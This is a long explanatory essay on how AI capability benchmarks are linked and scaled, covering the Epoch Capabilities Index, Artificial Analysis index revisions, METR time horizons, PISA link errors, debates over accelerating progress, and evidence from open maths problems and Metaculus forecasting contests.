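The three differences are similar, which supports using one shift for models that score between 60 and 80 on the old test. We can't tell from the data whether the difference would still be 20 for the much stronger models we want to add.

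Suppose a software fault lowered R's score on the new test from 60 to 54. The average difference becomes 22, and every later model gets two points too many. Testing the later models more carefully would not help, because the error is in the shift. Comparisons between two later models are still correct, since both have the same extra points, but the series shows two points of false progress at the join.

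When a third test replaces the second, its scores on the joined series contain the errors from both joins. If each join has an independent standard error of 2 points, the standard error after four joins is 4 points, because some errors cancel. If every join is off by 2 points in the same direction, the total error is 8 points.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Adding a constant is a crude way to link tests, especially when scores are near 0% or 100%. Exam designers developed a better method called item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. In the two-parameter version, the chance that test-taker i answers question j correctly is

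p = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve, θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The question's discrimination, a, determines how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Someone whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if a is 1 and an 88% chance if a is 2.

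A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit all the recorded answers. If every model does badly on a new test, their results on other tests show whether the models are weak or the new questions are hard. The program can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as a chain of other models and tests connects them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used this formula to combine individual questions from several maths benchmarks into one index.

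The formula assumes that a weak enough test-taker scores close to zero, but guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options scores 25%. Epoch AI handled this problem on another benchmark by first rescaling each score so that guessing counts as 0% and a perfect score as 100%. A score of 40% on a four-option test would become 20%, because it is 15 points above guessing, a fifth of the 75 points between guessing and a perfect score.

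### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, since many of them have no published results for individual questions. The formula from Ho and colleagues is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The program had no information about release dates or computing power, so nothing in the formula forced newer models to come out ahead.

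The slope matters because the same change in capability moves scores more on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the public index. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a test of machine learning tasks.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. The predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

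The public index sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI fits all the values together and updates the data periodically, so an old model's score can change even if no one retests it.

The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. This works fairly well, as the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But a single number for each model can't account for different models being relatively strong on different benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini models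 did better than predicted on GeoBench.

The data also come from many testers, who often used different scaffolds. When a model had several scores on one benchmark under different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest, which favours models that people have tested often.

### Looking for targeted benchmarks

Ho and colleagues used their method to check whether developers had trained for particular benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as a possible target if any of eight leading developers had published a score on it. They estimated models' capabilities from nine of these benchmarks and, separately, from ten that the developers had not reported. All 19 dated from 2024 or later, which made the two groups similar in difficulty.

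Estimates made separately are on different scales, so the two groups needed to share a benchmark. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark in turn as this anchor and averaged the results. Their estimates of model capability were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. They describe this difference as a sixth of a year of progress, which matches the faster rate they found for models since 2024. At their overall rate of 0.55 units a year, it is closer to a fifth of a year.

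Even this small difference may be due to chance. Depending on the anchor, 10% to 37% of random divisions of the benchmarks gave a difference at least as large. The result is good evidence against a very large advantage on reported benchmarks. But the random divisions varied so much that a real advantage would probably have to be about twice the observed difference, or four to five months of progress, to be distinguishable from chance.

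This test would miss some kinds of targeting, however large their effect. If all models gained equally on a benchmark, the program would estimate that the benchmark was easier. If developers also trained for unreported benchmarks, or if practice for one coding test raised scores on others, scores on reported and unreported benchmarks would rise together. Publication is also a rough sign of targeting, because a single score from one developer puts a benchmark in the reported group for every model.

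An average over all models also can't show whether newer models gained more than older ones, which would make a trend too steep. Comparing the growth rates in the two groups would test this more directly.

### Anchors and link errors in education

Exam questions become less useful once students have seen them, so exam boards write new tests and then have to compare students who took different ones. A common solution is to repeat a small set of anchor questions from one test to the next and keep them secret. If this year's students do as well as last year's on the anchors but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder.

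The anchors can become easier or harder, a problem known as anchor drift. Suppose a test has ten anchor questions, and schools start to teach the topic of one of them. The share of correct answers rises from 50% to 80% on that question and stays the same on the other nine. The average across all ten rises by three percentage points, which looks like a general improvement in students' ability.

Test makers can find a leaked anchor question by comparing it with the other anchors, and then leave it out of the link. But if all ten anchors leaked, they would become easier together, and the comparison would not reveal the leak.

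Even good anchors leave some uncertainty. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes an estimate of this uncertainty, called the link error, for PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) describes how statisticians calculate the link error from the differences between countries' original results and the same results placed on a newer scale. The link error is larger when these differences vary more from country to country.

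For reading scores between 2000 and 2018, the link error was 4.04 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 8 points either way. A country's average could therefore rise by 5 points over those 18 years with no improvement in reading. Testing more students would not reduce the link error.

Larger changes are easier to trust. Between 2018 and 2022, average scores fell by almost 15 points in maths and 10 in reading, according to the OECD's *Changes in performance and equity in education between 2018 and 2022*. *The status of global education*, a set of slides on the results, adds that the maths average had never before changed by more than four points. If the link error were again about four points, the fall in maths would be nearly four times that error, while a four-point change could easily be an artefact of the link. The OECD also cautions that the maths test changed emphasis in 2022, so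 the comparison partly reflects what the test covered.

Epoch AI's margins of error are less complete than PISA's, because Epoch AI calculates them as if its formula were correct. But Ho and colleagues ran a useful check 100 times, each time leaving out some of the benchmarks at random and refitting the rest. The growth rate had a median of 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Even this range leaves out any error that affects most of the benchmarks in the same way.

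In 1995 the College Board deliberately changed the scale of the SAT, an American university entrance test. It had set the scale in 1941 so that the average score was 500. By the early 1990s, when a much broader group of students took the test, the averages were about 425 in the verbal section and 475 in maths. The board "recentered" the scale to bring both averages back to about 500, so a student near the verbal average could get about 75 points more for the same performance. It also published tables for converting old scores to new ones, so people could still compare students from before and after the change.

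### Changing the formula of a composite index

A composite index combines several benchmarks, usually by taking a weighted average. If its owner swaps an easy benchmark for a hard one without linking them, every model's score falls.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has revised its Intelligence Index several times. In January 2026, version 4.0 replaced three older benchmarks with new ones. The Decoder reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50, and VentureBeat describes the change as a deliberate attempt to leave room for improvement. In June, version 4.1 gave more weight to tasks in which models use tools over many steps.

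The scores below come from Aigazine for version 3.0, The Decoder and MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* for version 4.0, and Artificial Analysis (2026) for version 4.1.

| Revision | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
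| 4.0 to 4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 |

The models had not become worse. No conversion table like the SAT's could undo these revisions, because they changed some models' scores more than others. In January, Gemini 3 Pro went from three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 to one point behind. In June, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11 points while Claude Opus 4.8 lost 5, so the gap between them grew from about 4 points to 10.

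Some revisions matter much less. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI graders for three benchmarks and updated a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. But revisions soon add up. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions between January and November 2026. None of the ten benchmarks in version 3.0 remains in its original form in version 5.0.1.

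In September, Artificial Analysis dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond from its index and doubled the weight of private test material to 40% to make the index harder to game. Such changes are useful for comparing current models, but scores from different versions of the index don't form one trend. The blogger datamager notes that the top score was 69 in August 2025, when GPT-5 was new, and only 61 after GPT-5.6 came out.

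To recover the trend, datamager linked four versions of the index. The method keeps the ability estimates of existing models fixed, uses their scores on each new benchmark to estimate its difficulty, and then places newer models on the same scale. With o1 set at 1200, GPT-5 scored 1571 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1900, so the apparent fall became a substantial rise. Because the method holds old scores fixed, their stability doesn't show that they are right. As a more informative check, datamager measured old models again with a new set of benchmarks, and the results stayed within 1%.

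In *AI Trends*, Artificial Analysis now plots capability over time on its Progress Index, which uses item response theory, and compares current models on a separate Intelligence Index. Anyone who copies scores from the Intelligence Index still has to record which version they came from. The AI writer Raschka keeps an online gallery of models and has a program that checks the version before it updates any score.

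### What breaks a linked series

A link between two tests is unreliable if too few models have taken both. Suppose the difference between a model's two scores has a standard deviation of 6 points across models. The standard error of the estimated shift between the tests is then about 3.5 points with three shared models and about 1.7 with twelve. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed this rule, more models had surprisingly high or low estimates.

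As with METR's suites, the shared models must also be neither too weak nor too strong for the tests. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The newest benchmarks are a particular problem because most models score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are, which could make the first models to do well on them seem more capable than they are.

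Anthropic used its own version of Epoch AI's index, with many internal benchmarks added, to look for faster progress in Claude Mythos Preview. Scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable because too few results connect the internal and public data.

Leaked anchors can distort a series even if the newer tests are clean. In the example with models P, Q and R, the true difference between the tests was 20 points. If all three models had seen some of the old test's questions in training and scored 6 points too high on it, the difference would appear to be 26. Every later model would then get 6 points too many. For this reason datamager anchors the scale to existing models, which can't have seen a benchmark written after their training ended, while newer models may have seen it.

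Linking also fails if abilities don't rise together. Suppose models gain 5 points a year in general knowledge and 10 points a year in coding. A series that starts with knowledge tests and switches to coding tests will rise twice as fast after the switch, although neither ability has sped up. Adding more shared models would not prevent this, because they only align the two tests at the join, and the slope afterwards depends on what the new test measures.

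Specialised models can also distort the join. If most of the shared models are unusually good at coding, a new coding test will seem easier than it is, and models without that strength will get estimates that are too low. Publishing separate series for coding, knowledge and other abilities would show where they diverge, but each series would have fewer tests and fewer shared models to connect them.

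## Whether a unit of progress means the same along the scale

Linking tests puts many models on one scale, but it doesn't make the units of that scale equal. When the Earth's rotation was used to measure time, the units were unequal because days grew slightly longer from century to century. This was enough to make a body moving at constant speed seem to accelerate.

On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts. One degree Celsius, for example, is the same change in temperature at 10 degrees as at 80. Benchmark scores are not guaranteed to have this property, but claims about acceleration depend on it because they compare the size of recent gains with the size of earlier ones.

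### One set of results on three scales

Suppose a company releases one model a year, and each model takes the same test under the same conditions.

| Year | Correct answers | Right answers for each wrong one | Doublings of that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 80% | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 89% | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 94% | 16 | 4 |

Progress is slowing when measured in percentages, as the yearly gain shrinks from 17 points to 5. It is accelerating when measured in right answers per wrong one, and steady when measured in doublings of that ratio. All three columns put the models in the same order, and anyone can calculate one column from another, so the bend in the chart comes entirely from the choice of column.

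All the columns are correct. For someone who corrects the model's mistakes by hand, each year's improvement saves less additional work than the last, as the percentages suggest. But the average number of right answers before the first mistake doubles each year, as the ratios suggest, which matters to someone who lets the model run until it makes one.

### "Better" and "how much better"

Gregory Lewis, a critic of time horizons whom Drew Nguyen and Fithian cite, argues that benchmarks are decent evidence of which model is better but poor evidence of how much better it is. He divides the inference into two steps, from the score to whatever the test measures, and from that to what we care about. If both relationships are merely positive, the model with the higher score is probably more capable. But we could compare the sizes of gaps only if both relationships were almost as exact as physical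 laws. If one person answers six of ten maths questions correctly and another answers four, we can guess that the first is better at maths, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better.

Lewis makes an exception for games. Being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at chess, so a rating that gives the odds of winning measures something close to what we want to know. Being good at maths, however, is not the same as answering a particular set of questions.

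Statistical models don't remove the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and slope. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% therefore counts as one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. The two rises count as equal because of the assumed curve, not because of any observation of the models. Lewis thinks other S-shaped curves would fit about as well, though he expects the choice of curve to matter less than the choice of benchmarks.

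Time horizons look more promising because a minute is a real unit, but equal differences in minutes may not be equal differences in capability. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 719. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to minutes, the step between these two versions would be larger than the distance from no AI at all to Opus 4.5. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) compares GPT-2's two seconds with GPT-5's three hours and concludes that GPT-5 can do tasks 5,400 times "harder". The ratio of the times is correct, but it is hard to see why difficulty should have the same ratio.

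Lewis suggests that each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time a human needs by a constant. If so, exponential growth in a model's time horizon would reflect steady growth in ability. He notes that the time horizon doubles with each additional 6% or so of METR's tasks that a model solves, so a chart of scores is fairly straight while a chart of time horizons in minutes curves steeply upward.

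This argument is strongest against claims that AI progress in general is accelerating, and weaker when the question is specific. Someone who wants to know when AI will complete week-long programming tasks can extrapolate task length in minutes without assuming that minutes measure capability. The forecast could still fail for reasons other than the choice of unit. Lewis recommends replacing broad questions about capability with specific ones where possible.

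### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about measurement scales in 2023. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues had described "emergent" abilities, which larger language models had but smaller ones lacked. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. This suggested that dangerous abilities might also appear without warning.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied that the scoring had produced most of the jumps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the answer counts only if every step is right. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the chance of a correct answer goes from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. Steady improvement on each step then looks like a sudden jump in correct answers. When the researchers rescored arithmetic by GPT-3 models by how close each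 answer was to the correct one, the improvement became gradual.

Defenders of emergence answered that an almost correct sum is still wrong, so the abrupt curve may be the one that matters to users. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models' scores with how well the models predicted text, rather than with their size. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until the prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The choice of scale therefore explained many of the jumps but probably not all of them. Even where it did, a forecaster who extrapolates a smooth measure still has to convert the result into the measure people care about.

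### From 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated each task's difficulty from the AIs' successes and failures, and allowed the relationship between difficulty and human time to curve, provided that longer tasks never became easier on average.

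The relationship between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AIs was close to a straight line, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AIs than one of a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

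To check that the bend didn't just fit chance patterns more closely, they split the tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. They kept related tasks in the same group so that no task could be predicted from a near-copy. Their two flexible models were more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of these AIs fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For most individual AIs, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest AIs, the straight and bent versions gave nearly the same results.

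Nguyen and Fithian object to treating every tenfold increase as the same amount of progress. They do not dispute the overall exponential trend ("we do not challenge it here"), and their calculations do not use release dates.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also supports METR's chart. It gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores match METR's horizons more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own model do. METR's formula uses an AI's results on the whole suite, so one flat stretch has little effect on its estimates. The chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks, even if its labels in minutes are somewhat misleading.

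This also limits what the flat stretch can explain. If it had created the faster growth since 2024, that growth should look quite different in ability scores, which allow for the flat stretch, but the two curves nearly coincide. However, the ability scores assume that equal steps in the logarithm of the odds are equal steps in ability, so they can't be used to determine whether the scale is even in Lewis's sense.

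The longest of the 228 tasks takes people about 30 hours, and the relationship may not stay straight for longer tasks, such as those METR added in November. Another flat stretch there would make models' horizons jump with little improvement, and a steep one would make real improvement look like a stall. Human time may not be a useful unit in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding that found only a weak correlation between how long tasks take people and how often AIs succeed.

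### Errors in the human times

Even on a good scale, each task has to be placed correctly. In March 2026, METR estimated how much its results could change because of errors in the human task times and choices made in the analysis.

The S-shaped curve that METR fits to each model's results can lower a model's 50% time horizon when its results improve. The formula implies that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do, and those failures make the whole curve shallower. When METR altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. METR had warned in January that the formula has too few adjustable values to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement.

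| Source of error | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Capping every task at eight hours | 10–15% lower |

The human times are very noisy. According to METR, 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. The most extreme of a set of noisy values are usually exaggerated, so the longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than their labels. The inflated labels lengthen the measured horizons of strong models, which depend most on those tasks. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise.

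Better timings of long tasks would be expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Yet METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

These errors affect the trend, though less than they affect the level. Suppose the time horizon doubled six times in two years, and a correction lowers the newest model's horizon by 30% without changing the oldest one's. The correction removes about half a doubling, so the doubling time rises from 4 months to about 4.4.

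The reanalysis that ErnestScribbler published in November 2026 supports the same conclusion. METR treats each human time as known exactly, whereas this analysis allowed for the small number of timings, the attempts that failed and the tasks that no person completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but counting failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' confidence intervals also became 14% wider.

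An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but one that grows with task length does. Such an error could arise if the human times for harder tasks came from more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

Suppose ordinary programmers set the times for the one-hour tasks, while programmers who work twice as fast set the times for the eight-hour tasks. An ordinary programmer would need 16 hours for those longer tasks. If models' horizons go from one hour to eight in a year, METR records three doublings, or one every four months. Measured against ordinary programmers throughout, the horizon has doubled four times, or once every three months, so the published trend would understate how fast it is growing.

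METR's procedure could produce such a pattern even if it assigned people to tasks at random. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that the people being timed could drop tasks they weren't making progress on, that METR mostly stopped them at eight hours, and that it averaged only the successful attempts. The average for a hard task may therefore come mainly from fast people. But the noise METR described probably makes the longest tasks' labels too long, which has the opposite effect on the trend. It is unclear which error is larger.

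The level is especially sensitive to assumptions when human performance is the standard. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* bases its horizon on where the AI's success curve crosses the human one. If well-motivated people could work twice as fast as the people METR timed on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. But the estimated date when AI reaches human level would move only from early to late 2026.

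### Whether progress has sped up

METR's original study suggested that progress sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported the idea, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning tasks. Because Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, a constant doubling time counted as steady progress and only a shortening one as acceleration.

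Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date. A flexible curve can always fit the past well, so it judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early results, used it to predict later ones, then added a data point and repeated the process. The main test was the prediction error over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, because frequent small releases can make progress look faster. One version included only models that set a new record, and another included only the main releases from three leading companies.

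On three measures, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which first came out in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. They started from a higher level than the others and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best, with no sign of acceleration.

Several other upward curves predicted the three accelerating measures well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, similarly found that four reasonable curves fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

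AI progress may have sped up generally. The agreement between three measures supports this, and the result held however Epoch AI chose the models. But all three rely heavily on programming and maths and include many of the same models, so errors common to programming and maths tests would affect all three.

A later study, *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used the company's internal data and found a further speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That earlier period already included reasoning models, so their arrival can't explain the whole difference. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with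 no change of pace before or after it. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made a single jump harder to defend. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published part relies largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, so it has the same problem of deciding what counts as an equal step.

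Another reading is that progress sped up only on easily checked work. This is plausible because in reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for successful attempts, which is much easier when a program can check a calculation or run some code. Epoch AI warns that its result may not extend to work without such checks. METR's November 2026 update seems consistent with this, since models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. For example, Newsroom America reports that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

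Those results show that the models were weaker at judgment in November. To find out whether their judgment had also been improving more slowly, someone would have to give the same tasks to older models.

WeirdML V2 doesn't fit this reading well, because a program scores its tasks too. Epoch AI suggests the reason may be that the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on in training. If so, the speed-up followed what developers trained for, and automatic checking was necessary but not sufficient. The exception is also weak evidence by itself, because WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change of pace.

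Lewis proposes that a change in the scale itself made progress look faster. He finds that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and that they concentrate on maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. METR's suite also changes in kind as its tasks get longer. The shortest tasks are single steps, while the longer ones require many steps in a row, which can turn a small improvement per step into a large one per task, as in the dispute over emergence. METR's trend steepens roughly where models finish the single-step tasks. WeirdML V2 is a single test without such a change in its tasks, and its trend does not steepen. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive.

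In its January revision, METR (2026) showed that the choice of tasks can change a growth rate, but the revision made growth only about 26% faster, whereas Epoch AI found a two- to threefold change. The effect of noise in the human times also seems too small to explain a change that large. The difference in sharpness between benchmarks that Lewis describes could explain a good part of it, but only if the formula behind the Epoch index fails to correct for sharpness. The formula estimates each benchmark's sharpness so that a sharper test won't exaggerate gains. Lewis replies that this correction works only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, which he doubts.

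The jump that Epoch AI found is more certain than the difference in slopes. If a reasoning model outscores an ordinary model released in the same month, no order-preserving change of scale can reverse their ranking, but such a change can make one slope twice or half as steep as another. The evidence therefore favours a real improvement in maths and programming when reasoning models arrived, followed by faster progress whose exact rate is uncertain. The evidence for a speed-up in every kind of work is much weaker.

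Models from slower developers could help separate a real speed-up from an uneven scale. If the scale is stretched at a certain level, these models should also seem to speed up when they reach it, even a year later. If the leading developers improved faster because of a new training method, models that enter the same range without it should keep their old pace. Astronomers had a similar check in Mercury and the Sun, which moved at different speeds and so gave different readings of the same clock. Epoch AI's comparison used record-setting models and the main releases of three leading companies, so it did not include this test.

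## Evidence that does not pass through a benchmark

Astronomers could be sure about the Earth's rotation once they had clocks that did not depend on it, and atomic time later gave them a very steady one. AI researchers similarly need measures of progress that do not depend on benchmarks. The November 2026 update to METR's time horizons, by Kinniment and colleagues, is titled in part "getting harder to measure". Open mathematical problems, forecasting contests and studies of people at work all avoid some of the weaknesses of benchmarks, but each relies on its own standard, which can also change over time.

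### Open mathematical problems

An unsolved problem has no answer key that could be wrong or leak. Once someone translates a proof into a formal language, a program such as Lean can check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but the result doesn't depend on a test maker's scale or on a grader who may become stricter.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten such problems, each with a Lean certificate. An internal version of the company's Astra model found the solutions. The tokens needed would have cost about $2,000 in total at the public price of Sol, another OpenAI model.

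A much larger release followed in October. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers, sorted into 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore solved or made substantial progress on about 9% of the problems. Almost every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof may contain errors, and estimated that each result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

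The best-known single case came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or for this problem, and was trying it on a collection of Erdős's questions. Mathematicians had failed to settle the conjecture for 80 years, so a leaked answer or a lenient grader can't explain the result.

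A problem listed as "open" may already have been solved, though. eWeek describes the backlash in October 2025 after OpenAI researchers claimed that GPT-5 had made mathematical breakthroughs. The model had found existing solutions in the literature to problems that a website listed as open.

Solved problems show what a model can do, but counting them is a poor way to measure how fast models improve. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem. A company that tries 100 problems can expect to solve one, and if it tries 4,000 the next year with the same model, it can expect to solve 40. Anyone who saw only the successes would conclude that AI had improved enormously. Companies often don't report their failures, but OpenAI helpfully said roughly how many problems it had tried. *Openai Mathematics release spans 722 manuscripts across 372 families* (Shaw, 2026) reports that AGMAI, a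 mathematicians' advisory group, also wants developers to disclose prompts and computing costs. Without these details, readers could mistake the results of a bigger budget for improvement in the model.

The problems also vary in difficulty. Specialists have worked on some for decades without success, while hardly anyone has seriously tried others. Models will tend to solve the easier ones first, so the number solved each year could fall even as models improve.

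A success rate has the same weakness. In June 2026, the best of four AI systems got six or seven out of ten research problems basically right in a contest called First Proof (Howlett 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). OpenAI reported a 9% success rate four months later, but on different problems, so the lower rate doesn't mean AI got worse. Scaffolds matter here too. Nature reports that a scaffold built on ChatGPT by a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, ranked above ChatGPT alone. It also reports that all four systems failed to solve the same three problems, and a list of successes would leave out such failures.

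OpenAI's 4,000 problems would make a better measure if the company published the list and tried each new model on the unsolved ones with the same budget. It would also have to rerun the October model on them, because that model would probably solve a few by luck on a second attempt.

### Forecasting against people

The answer to a question about a future event can't leak, because nobody knows it yet. But forecasting questions have no absolute scale of difficulty, so forecasters can only be compared with one another. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record would be unimpressive if the questions were about whether the sun would rise tomorrow.

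Metaculus, a forecasting website, therefore gives the same new questions to AI bots and to ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros. It combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, which it chooses by their results on other questions, and compares them with the Pros' combined forecasts. If a yes-or-no question turns out yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(b/p)

where b and p are the probabilities of yes that the bots and the Pros gave. If the bots say 76% and the Pros 80%, the bots score about −5. On a harder question, where they say 38% and 40%, the score is the same, so the difference in difficulty cancels out. It doesn't always cancel completely. If a question is so easy that the teams say 98% and 99%, the bots score only −1, so a season with many easy questions would narrow the gap.

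These are the bots' average scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) and *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bots against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
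| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to +2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero (p = 0.935) |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%.

The bots clearly caught up after mid-2025. Between the April-to-June season and the following spring, the gap shrank by almost 19 points, though given the two seasons' intervals, the true change could be anywhere from about 10 to 28 points. A different mix of questions doesn't explain the gain, since the bots improved on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numerical questions alike. Over the first four seasons the gap seemed to widen, but Wilson notes that the bots' true score might have been about −15 throughout.

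The results also depend on how Metaculus combines and scores forecasts. In spring 2026 the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, which is unlikely to be luck, but the teams were almost level on points because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In summer, a team of all 274 bots would have scored −12.08 instead of −0.26.

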